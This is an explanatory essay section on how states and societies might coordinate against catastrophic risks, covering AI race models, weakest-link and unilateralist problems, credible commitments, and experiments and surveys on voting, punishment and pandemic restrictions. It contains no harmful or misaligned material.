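Hobbes's remedy is an authority that makes everyone contribute. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, suggest that global institutions could tax or sanction countries that refuse to contribute and compensate those that do. They also discuss an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. If governments care only about their own citizens, the US government counts about 4 per cent of the lives at stake in an extinction and the Chinese government 17 per cent. A world government would count all of them, but its motive to prevent extinction would be only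 about 24 times as strong as the American government's and 6 times as strong as the Chinese government's, which Thorstad thinks is too little to make extinction very unlikely. Jebari and Adler reply that a world system would reduce risk mainly by ending wars and arms races. This reply works well for weapons and AI, because rivalry makes them more dangerous, but less well for asteroids and natural pandemics.

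### When trust is enough

In the opening payoff table, parties A and B each did better by going ahead, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, or trust dilemma, each party prefers to hold back if the other does, and goes ahead only if it fears the other will.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A state has a strong reason to race only if it expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. But the same advantage makes racing dangerous. Rivals who expect it may attack the state's data centres before it finishes building the system, and a system stronger than every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it.

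Whether the danger changes the game depends on the probabilities and payoffs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause, which they treat as perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. The states are equally capable, and one that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If only one races, it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C* and the other expects −0.15*C*. If both race, each expects 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

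| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 0.275 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.025 | Pause if at least 81% sure that the other will |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.65 | −1.5 | −1.075 | Pause if at least 27% sure that the other will |

Trust between states can help only if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that threshold, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 0.425 for racing. Above it, the states need good evidence about each other's behaviour, such as inspections of data centres, but not a ruler above them. They can also lower the threshold by agreeing to share the benefits. It falls to about 1.3 if the loser gets 30 per cent of what the winner gains.

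Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only chance of catching up. Trust cannot solve this, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a bargain for such cases, in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under the right conditions, both keep to the bargain out of self-interest, with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help from those it catches trying to build a bomb.

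These results depend on what governments believe. If one state puts *C* at 1 and its rival puts it at 10, the first will race whatever the rival does. Knowing this, the rival does better to race too, for a payoff of −1.075 rather than −1.5. A government that doubts the danger can thus lead one that fears it to race. Roussel and colleagues think that growing public and expert concern is making a pause more likely. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The surveys they cite measure the opinions of citizens and researchers rather than of the few officials who would decide. In a dictatorship, those officials' opinions could be very different from the ones surveyed.

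### When one failure ruins everything

Some dangers can be avoided only if every party complies. If 195 states have promised not to make a certain virus, and each keeps its promise with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all comply, each state's probability of breaking its promise could be no more than about 1 in 1,850. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link problem in 1983. The calculation assumes that states fail independently. If they tend to comply or cheat together, the chance that all comply is higher than 14 per cent, though it can never exceed 99 per cent.

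Central enforcement helps a great deal here. If an inspectorate stops nine out of ten violations, each state's reliability rises to 0.999 and the chance that nobody releases the virus rises to 82 per cent. If the inspectorate itself has a 5 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake, such as letting a sample escape from its own laboratory, the chance of survival falls to 78 per cent, still far above the 14 per cent without enforcement.

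The result is different if only five states can make the virus. Without an inspectorate, the chance that all five comply is 95.1 per cent. With a perfect one it would be 99.5 per cent, and with one that has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake it is 94.5 per cent, slightly worse than having none. Central control is therefore most valuable against weapons that almost anyone can make, like those in Bostrom's easy nukes example. It is much less worthwhile for technologies that only a few great powers can build, as long as those powers are fairly reliable.

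Hirshleifer contrasted weakest-link problems with best-shot problems, in which one success is enough. Finding a vaccine is an example. If five laboratories try different methods and each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is only 3 per cent. A central authority that put all the money into its favourite method would lose this advantage. A world government would face both kinds of problem in the same epidemic, since it would want nobody to release the virus and many people to look for a cure.

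### When anyone can act

States and scientists can also cause disasters while trying to help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin released some imported rabbits for hunting, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. Many others could have released rabbits and had not done so, but one landowner's misjudgment was enough to cause the damage.

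In one model, a project has a true value that nobody knows. Each party estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single party then wrongly approves the project 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one party approves it is about 50 per cent with four parties and 97 per cent with twenty. This happens even though no party is selfish or biased, because the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, and that estimate is likely to be higher when there are more parties.

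The usual remedy is to make one decision for the whole group, but there are several ways to do that. The table compares a harmful project, worth −1, with a beneficial one, worth 1, in the model with five parties.

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One of the five decides for all | 16% | 84% |
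| A majority of the five decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A single ruler is much safer than letting anyone act alone, but a majority vote is better than a single ruler at both blocking harmful projects and allowing good ones. Requiring everyone's consent is safest against harmful projects, but good projects often fail as well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg count this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Requiring everyone's consent also resembles Deudney's proposal, described by Jebari and Adler, that several separate authorities should have to agree before anyone can use a weapon of mass destruction.

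"Divided power" can mean that anyone may act or that many must agree, and these have opposite effects on a dangerous technology. A liberal democracy may have private laboratories that can each take a risk alone and a legislature that needs a majority to restrain them. It can correct this by having a licensing board or a vote decide whether to take the risk, without giving that decision to one ruler. Voting loses its advantage over one person's judgment if the voters all make the same mistake, for example because they rely on the same faulty report.

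Groups can sometimes coordinate without any authority. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. Parties who cannot communicate can each raise their own standard. In one version of the model with four parties, each should act only if it estimates the project's value at above 1, instead of above 0. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws only shift the problem from individuals or groups to countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

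They also concede that history may not support their advice to conform, because many mavericks turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, makes this its main point. The objection is strong for leaks, books and most inventions, where society can recover from a mistake. It is much weaker for releasing a virus, because one fatal failure would outweigh the benefits of a thousand successful mavericks.

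### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and a maximum *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

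Suppose that no team knows even its own ability. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know more. The table gives the results for *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

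| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, and so does more knowledge, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

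In the model, five teams that had no information could cut their risk from 60 per cent to zero by merging into two. If they stayed separate but halved their enmity, for example by sharing the profits, the risk would fall to 20 per cent. These results support having fewer and friendlier rivals. They give less support to a single project under one authority, because the model leaves out the dangers that such a project would add. The model assumes that a team that chooses full safety never has an accident and that no winner uses its AI to seize power.

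In the original model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, it is still more dangerous for states to know each other's abilities than only their own. When luck matters more, openness is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. A rule requiring states to publish their progress could therefore help early in a race and do harm near the end.

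Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare regime types. They assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, races involving autocracies are therefore riskier, partly because a democracy facing a careless rival becomes less careful too. This result depends on the assumption, which is doubtful when the disaster would kill everyone, since a dictator willing to lose 100,000 soldiers may be as unwilling to die as any president.

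### What rulers know and what they want

An authority that could stop every race would still have to decide what to allow. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner can gather the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people who often cannot put it into words. They reveal it when they choose what to buy at a given price. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that this still holds with advanced AI, because a computer that can combine more information than any ministry could must first get that information from people.

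Hayek's argument counts heavily against a government that tries to direct all research and production, but less against a ban on one substance. To ban a chemical used to make a weapon, officials mainly need to find out who has it. They face Hayek's problem when they must decide which hospitals and factories may keep using it and what everyone else should use instead.

Officials may also conceal what they know. If news of a laboratory leak has to pass through five levels of officials, and each has a 20 per cent chance of suppressing it for fear of punishment, the news reaches the top only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). With five separate routes, each just as unreliable, at least one report would get through 86 per cent of the time. A free press, courts and an opposition provide such routes. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a related dilemma in the 1990s. The more a dictator frightens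 people, the less he can learn about what they really think. Cameras everywhere would help him somewhat, but officials would still have to tell him what the cameras showed, unless machines did.

A ruler who knows about a danger may still not want to spend money on it. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, assumes that leaders want to stay in power and must therefore satisfy a winning coalition, the supporters they cannot do without. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on either gifts to the coalition or a public health system worth $300 to every citizen. If the coalition is 1,000 generals and officials, the gifts come to $1 million each and win far more support than the health system would. If it is 5 million voters, the gifts come to only $200 each, so the health system is the better way to win their support.

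Goldstein and Salib expect this incentive to last into the far future, however large the electorate becomes. It needs some qualification for existential risk, because the generals in a dictator's coalition would also die in an extinction and so want to prevent one. The theory gives more cause for concern where the elite can protect itself separately, with bunkers or a private stock of vaccine. Voters in a democracy may also prefer $200 now to protection against a disaster they do not expect to see.

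The political scientist Elinor Ostrom questioned whether a central authority is needed. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people would ruin any shared resource unless the state managed it or divided it into private property. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* recounts one of Ostrom's best-known counterexamples, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place a day, so everybody got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, since anyone who took another's place would find its rightful user there.

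Ostrom later argued that many overlapping centres, from cities to groups of states, could deal with climate change in a similar way, learning from each other without waiting for a global treaty. This is plausible for emissions, because each cut helps a little and a few cheats do limited damage. The fishers of Alanya also faced limited damage, since one boat in the wrong place spoiled one day's catch, and they could all see it. Preventing a hidden laboratory from killing millions is a weakest-link problem, and overlapping centres reduce that danger only if they make someone more likely to notice in time.

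### When the first mistake is fatal

Goldstein and Salib put particular weight on error correction. Voters who do not know which policy is best can still notice that things are going badly and remove the government without bloodshed. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when the consequences of policies will be harder to predict and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for centuries.

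Voters can correct a mistake only if they survive it. Suppose that a type of experiment causes one accident a year, and that each accident has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving twenty years is 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) if the government never bans the experiment, and 90 per cent if it does so after the first accident. If every accident is fatal, learning from accidents is impossible, and survival depends only on how careful the government was beforehand.

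Error correction therefore helps against existential risks to the extent that warnings come before a catastrophe. It gives open societies an advantage when accidents are visible and a free press reports them, but much less of one against a black ball that comes without warning. A general election every four or five years is also too slow for most emergencies, although courts, regulators and legislatures can act sooner.

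The case for error correction is stronger when the remedy itself may be the mistake. If a government sets up surveillance against a danger that turns out not to exist, voters in a democracy can abolish it later, but people under a totalitarian government would have to live with it. A society can therefore need both extreme caution about a technology and a way to reverse the rules it adopts out of caution.

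Goldstein and Salib's confidence in markets raises a similar difficulty. They argue that the harm one person's activity does to strangers is nearly always local, like a car crash. Engineered viruses and AIs that escape control are exceptions. They mention Bostrom's hypothesis mainly to suggest that rulers who fear well-armed citizens will have more reason to share wealth with them. Sharing wealth might win over the poor and the angry, but not Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

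### Promises between states

Two states may fail to reach an agreement even if both would gain from it. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons that apply even to perfectly rational governments.

One obstacle to coordination is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the Americans would give up the race, but they believed they were behind and built faster. In 1961 the Americans discovered that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honesty can be risky too, because a state that proves its missiles would survive a surprise attack may reveal where they are. Cryptography might one day let states prove such facts without giving away the details, but the software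 could be rigged. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote code for checking nuclear warheads that looked sound to expert readers but was rigged. The winning entry could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

The other reason states may fight when a deal would leave both better off is that they cannot bind themselves to keep it. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Each would lose 10 by fighting, so the first can expect 50 from a war and the second 30. Both would do better by dividing the territory 60 to 40. But if the first country's new land raises its chance of winning the next war to 75 per cent, the second could then expect only 15 from fighting, and the first could demand a new division that leaves it little more than that. The second country foresees this and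 fights now, while it can still expect 30. An agreement to pause AI development could fail in the same way if it left one side stronger and free to make new demands.

Assadi discusses a remedy economists first proposed for climate treaties, in which each state deposits money in advance and loses it if it breaks the agreement. In the payoff table for A and B, a deposit of 3 would have the same effect as the fine of 3 but would not require a world government. The states would still need someone they both trust to hold the deposits, and a way to detect cheating. No deposit would be large enough to deter a state that could rule the world by breaking the agreement.

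Repeated dealings can also keep states cooperating. If A and B meet repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats, cheating yields 4 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperation yields 2 every time. Cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. A dictator therefore has much more reason to protect his reputation if he expects to rule for thirty years than if he fears a coup next month. A technology that gives the winner permanent supremacy removes this incentive in both cases, because there is no next round.

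Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can make more credible threats and promises, because voters punish those who back down in public. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that this advantage is smaller than it seems, since party colleagues or generals can also punish many dictators. Rulers whom nobody at home can punish are the least credible, and a totalitarian ruler in full control is the extreme case. Goldstein and Salib describe a domestic version of the same problem. A frightened elite may promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that it can break the promise once the danger of revolution has passed, so it has to give them the vote to be believed. A democracy's promises can also be doubted, because the next government may win election by promising to leave a treaty that the current one signed.

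A world of totalitarian states would face the same dilemma as A and B, because control over citizens does not restrain rulers. The rulers' mistakes might also become more dangerous. Suppose, in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model, that each of nine states can carry out a project worth −1. The chance that at least one state goes ahead is 79 per cent if one person decides in each state, and 25 per cent if each state requires a majority of five people who judge independently.

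## Experiments and surveys on cooperation, voting and giving up liberties

In formal models, players work out their own interests and act on them. Real people also care about fairness, distrust strangers and sometimes keep promises against their own interest, so economists pay volunteers to play similar games and watch what they do. Because the stakes are small, the results are better evidence of whether ordinary people will accept and obey a protective rule than of how anyone would act in a deadly crisis.

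### Avoiding a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing the rest of their money, with ten groups playing at each level.

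| Chance of losing the rest | Each player's expected money if nobody pays | Each player's money if all pay €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, players could expect to keep more money by not paying, so the failures are unsurprising. At 90 per cent, they could expect five times as much money from success as from doing nothing, but half the groups still failed. The low-risk result does not carry over directly to extinction, because people facing a 10 per cent chance of death have far more than €40 to lose. But it suggests that people will pay little to prevent a disaster they think unlikely. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a later version in which players started with unequal sums of between €20 and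 €60 and did not share the burden fairly.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players, unlike Milinski's, don't know how much their group must contribute to avoid a loss. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into forty groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid five cents to each member. If the group bought too few, every member also lost money, usually €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges weren't binding.

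| What the players knew | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid disaster, they could meet the target by buying 15 each. Anyone who bought only ten would save €5 but cost everyone, including themselves, €15, so 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the number needed could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A chip cost its buyer €1 and brought each player 20 cents, made up of 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip returned. The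 ten players together gained €2 from it, so the group did best if everyone bought all 20 chips, but each player did better by leaving the purchase to others. On average, players pledged about 16 chips each and bought fewer than eight.

This is discouraging for dangerous technologies, since nobody knows how many laboratories can work on a lethal virus before one of them leaks it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation in the experiment, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well worth avoiding, whereas a government may doubt that AI is dangerous at all. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging, reporting that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs, for example with a treaty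 that restricts trade with countries that stay out. If countries would lose more from the restrictions than they gain from free riding, they will want to join as long as they expect others to, without a world government to force them.

The two groups that failed despite knowing the target each failed because one player bought far fewer chips than promised. Two players out of 200 thus made two of the twenty groups lose. At that 1 per cent failure rate, 195 states would have only a 14 per cent chance of full compliance. Talking does not necessarily help with such people. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another game of this type, in which messages between players made groups more successful but committed free riders ignored them. Free riders only want to save money, and none of these experiments included a player who wanted the disaster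 to happen.

### Votes that bind everyone

One way to deal with a selfish minority is to let the majority decide for everyone. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a game where selfish players harmed later players, who could not retaliate. Groups of five, called generations, shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a generation took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance that another generation would follow. Evonomics reports that the players were workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

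A purely selfish player would take all 20 units. When people chose individually, 68 per cent took 10 or fewer, but the others took so much that only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were still full. None was full by the fourth. The researchers then had each generation vote, and gave every member the median proposal, the middle one of the five when ranked. If three players proposed 10 and two proposed 20, everyone got 10 and the pool survived. All 20 pools under voting lasted until the game ended.

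The vote worked partly because it let three moderate players overrule two greedy ones. It also made people less greedy, raising the share who proposed ten or fewer to 88 per cent. Many people are willing to make a sacrifice if others do the same, and the vote guaranteed that the others would.

The experiment did not include rule by one person, but a simple calculation allows a comparison with voting. If 88 per cent of people would choose a sustainable amount, and one player picked at random decides for each generation, the pool has an 88 per cent chance of surviving each generation and a 53 per cent chance of surviving five. If a majority of five players decides instead, the chances are 98.6 and 93 per cent. Voting loses this advantage if most people are selfish, and a far-sighted ruler would then do better. Such a ruler would be hard to find, however, because people who compete for absolute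 power are unlikely to be typical of the population.

Hauser and colleagues also tried a vote that bound only three of the five players. The other two took what they liked, without knowing the result. In computer simulations based on the players' actual choices, 84 per cent of pools survived fifteen generations when the vote bound everyone and 1.5 per cent when it bound only three. The researchers compare this partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which did not bind every country.

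The successful treatment therefore combined a democratic decision with perfect enforcement. The software prevented anyone from taking more than the vote allowed, at no cost and without watching anybody. A real government would need inspectors or police to do something similar, and to stop people from making a virus at home it might need the cameras that Bostrom describes. The experiment supports keeping democracy while restricting what individuals may do, but it did not test how intrusive the restriction would have to be.

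The sacrifice required of players was also small. When the researchers lowered the amount a generation could safely take, voting became less reliable. Each ten-unit reduction cut the chance that a pool would survive a generation by about 15 percentage points. Even at a limit of 30 units, when players had to give up 70 per cent of what they could have taken, voting did much better than free choice.

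In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the game with 415 online workers. They set the limit at 40 units but told half the groups only that it lay between 30 and 50. Players earned $0.75 for taking part and up to $1 more from the pool. Groups that knew the limit kept within it 17 per cent of the time without a vote and 88 per cent with one. For groups that knew only the range, the figures were 23 and 85 per cent.

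So voting seems to solve much of the problem that Barrett and Dannenberg's students could not overcome, but the evidence is limited. Each treatment had only ten pools, and in simulations that recombined the players at random, uncertainty did reduce voting's success rate from 90 to 78 per cent. Hauser worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. The players also voted directly on the amount to take, while citizens of large countries usually elect representatives. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment from 2016 in which elected representatives made cooperation worse.

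### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Enforcing a rule takes less effort if people obey it willingly. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) looked for a way to measure whether people obey a rule more readily because they chose it. Simply comparing groups that chose a rule with groups that had it imposed would be misleading, since groups that vote for a strict rule probably contain more cooperative people to begin with.

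In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University in the United States earned an average of $24.68 for about half an hour. In groups of four, they played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, worth a dollar, and two who defected got 40 each. If only one defected, that player got 60 and the other got 10. Cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth.

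The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, which would cut that player's 60 points to 48. In some groups the computer counted the votes. In others it ignored them and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned which had happened. Because the researchers knew how each student had voted, they could compare students who wanted the same rule and got it, some by vote and others at random.

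| How the student voted | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

In the first round after the vote, the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group had chosen it and by 36 when the computer had imposed it, after adjusting for how participants had voted. The fine's supporters accounted for the whole difference. Its opponents behaved the same either way in that round, but for a few rounds afterwards they too cooperated more in groups that had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners.

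The fine was deliberately weak. Cooperating was still the better choice only for a player who was at least 94 per cent sure that the partner would cooperate too. A fine of more than 30 points on every defection would have made cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did, and a selfish player would have obeyed it whoever had imposed it. Consent therefore matters most where punishment is mild or detection unlikely. A totalitarian state could try to replace consent with harsher penalties, but it would then have to catch people who did not want to comply.

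Forty-seven per cent of the students voted against the fine, though it could have made them all better off. Voting therefore made students more likely to obey a good rule but did not guarantee that the group would adopt it. The benefit may also occur only when people depend on each other. *The Democracy Effect*, by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, confirmed the original result with a new statistical method but found no such effect in an experiment where students did a task and were paid regardless of anyone else's effort.

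### Who holds the power to punish

Students in laboratory experiments may not be typical of people who live under real authorities. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman therefore studied a similar question in rural Uganda, in an experiment published in 2011. Their 1,543 players belonged to 50 farmers' associations, which sell members' crops together to negotiate better prices. Each member is tempted to sell privately to a middleman, but if too many do, the association loses its bargaining power.

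In each round, a farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly divided them between a private account and a common one. The researchers doubled the common money and shared it equally among about ten players. Farmers therefore got back only a fifth of each coin they gave, although the group gained. Some groups played six rounds with no punishment. In others, one player became a monitor after two rounds and could spend a coin to take three from anyone who had given too little. A lottery chose some monitors, and the players elected others by secret ballot.

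Farmers gave 15 per cent more under a randomly chosen monitor than with no monitor, and 25 per cent more under an elected one. The difference between elected and randomly chosen monitors appeared in the first round with a monitor, before anyone had seen how the monitors would behave. After being punished, farmers raised their next contribution by almost one coin if the monitor was elected, and by about half a coin if the monitor was randomly chosen.

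Baldassarri and Grossman attribute this to legitimacy, meaning that people feel more obliged to obey an authority they helped to choose. Elected monitors were more often male, wealthy and educated, but those traits did not predict how much others gave. Stricter enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause. By the final round, elected monitors were punishing people who had given as much as 37 per cent of their coins, on average, compared with 25 per cent for monitors chosen by lottery. This cannot explain the gap in the first round with a monitor, but it may have helped to maintain it later.

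Participants who gave more in the game were also more cooperative in their associations, which suggests that the game reflected how people behave outside it. But a neighbour chosen by lottery is very different from a dictator. Most of the increase in giving came from having any monitor at all, which supports Hobbes's case for having an authority as much as it supports the case for electing one. The result also suggests that people may obey a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery, but perhaps less readily than a body they have elected.

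*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known 2006 study in which people could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without these powers. The original had 84 players in one laboratory, and the repeat had 1,008 in seven. Five laboratories reproduced the advantage of groups with punishment, and the other two found a weaker one. By contrast, punishment by individual members failed to stop free riding in the game in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016). Cooperation lasted only when players could hand their power to punish to someone else. Many who cooperated but disliked punishing gave that power to people who were willing to punish for the group's benefit.

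That is close to Hobbes's account of how a sovereign arises, except that his subjects cannot take their power back. Other studies suggest when such an authority fails. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports that giving one player a monopoly on punishment stopped people from punishing cooperators out of spite, but did not raise cooperation when information about who had contributed was unreliable. *Punishment*, a review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee rather than profiting from the penalties. Both findings count against a government whose officials hide bad news and keep what they confiscate.

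None of these authorities came close to securing complete obedience. In the Brown University experiment, 28 per cent of students defected in the first round under a fine that their own group had chosen. That rate might be tolerable for taxes or carbon emissions, but not for a weakest-link problem such as preventing the release of a virus.

### Giving up liberties in a pandemic

COVID-19 allowed researchers to ask about civil liberties while people were losing them. In the largest study, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries and found that many were willing to trade some liberties for better public health. People at greater risk from the disease were more willing, while poorer people were less willing, perhaps because restrictions hurt them more. Willingness declined as the pandemic went on and then levelled off. It also changed when the researchers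 gave people new information.

Most people do not treat their liberties as untouchable, which makes it easier for a democracy to restrict them by consent. This flexibility is dangerous if a government controls what people hear about the threat. Support that fades within months is also a poor basis for a permanent measure.

People also seem more willing to give up rights for a danger they can already see. *Key factors affecting people's unwillingness to be confined during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a survey by Amat and colleagues, who collected 1,600 answers in Spain and the United States between 20 and 28 March 2020. Respondents were willing to surrender more rights because of the pandemic than because of climate change or international terrorism. Thousands of people were dying of the virus and Spain was under lockdown, so respondents were comparing a present emergency with two more distant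 ones. This is a problem for Bostrom's suggestion that governments build a surveillance system before a black ball appears, because voters would be least inclined to accept it then.

Support for restrictions depends heavily on how the question is worded. For *The effect of risk framing on support for restrictive government policy*, researchers asked 762 people in Russia how willing they were "to sacrifice some of your rights" to help stop the virus. The average answer was 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same people also rated 22 specific restrictions that the government had adopted or was discussing, and their total score averaged 93 out of 110, or 4.2 out of 5 per restriction. Support for criminal penalties for breaking quarantine averaged 2.9. People may therefore favour specific restrictions while disliking the general idea of losing rights, and dislike the punishment needed to enforce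 those restrictions even more. The sample was not representative, since 77 per cent were women, and some Russians may hesitate to criticise government policy in a survey.

Some survey questions also assume the point in dispute. *Would You Sacrifice Your Privacy to Protect Public Health?* asked people which should come first, individual freedoms or public health, "whenever such a trade-off is inevitable". A person could put health first and still believe that better ventilation would make surveillance unnecessary.

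People who support a measure can still care about what they lose. In the experiments in *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies* (2025), participants agreed that lifting COVID-19 measures would put people at risk, with an average of 5.4 on a seven-point scale. They agreed even more strongly that keeping the measures would restrict their own and others' freedom. A government that mistook consent for approval and kept the rules after the danger had passed would be misjudging people like these.

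### World government and advanced AI

Surveys suggest that public support for a world government depends on its form. In a study published in 2024, Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli asked people in 17 countries about the idea and randomly varied how they described it. Support was higher when they described a democratic world government that would deal only with global problems than when they left its form open. Americans were notably less favourable than people elsewhere, which is a serious obstacle because no world government could control AI or nuclear weapons without the United States.

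Someone can favour such a body without agreeing to wear a camera. Respondents also did not have to consider a specific decision that went against them, such as a foreign majority closing their country's laboratories. Support for the principle might shrink quickly in such a case.

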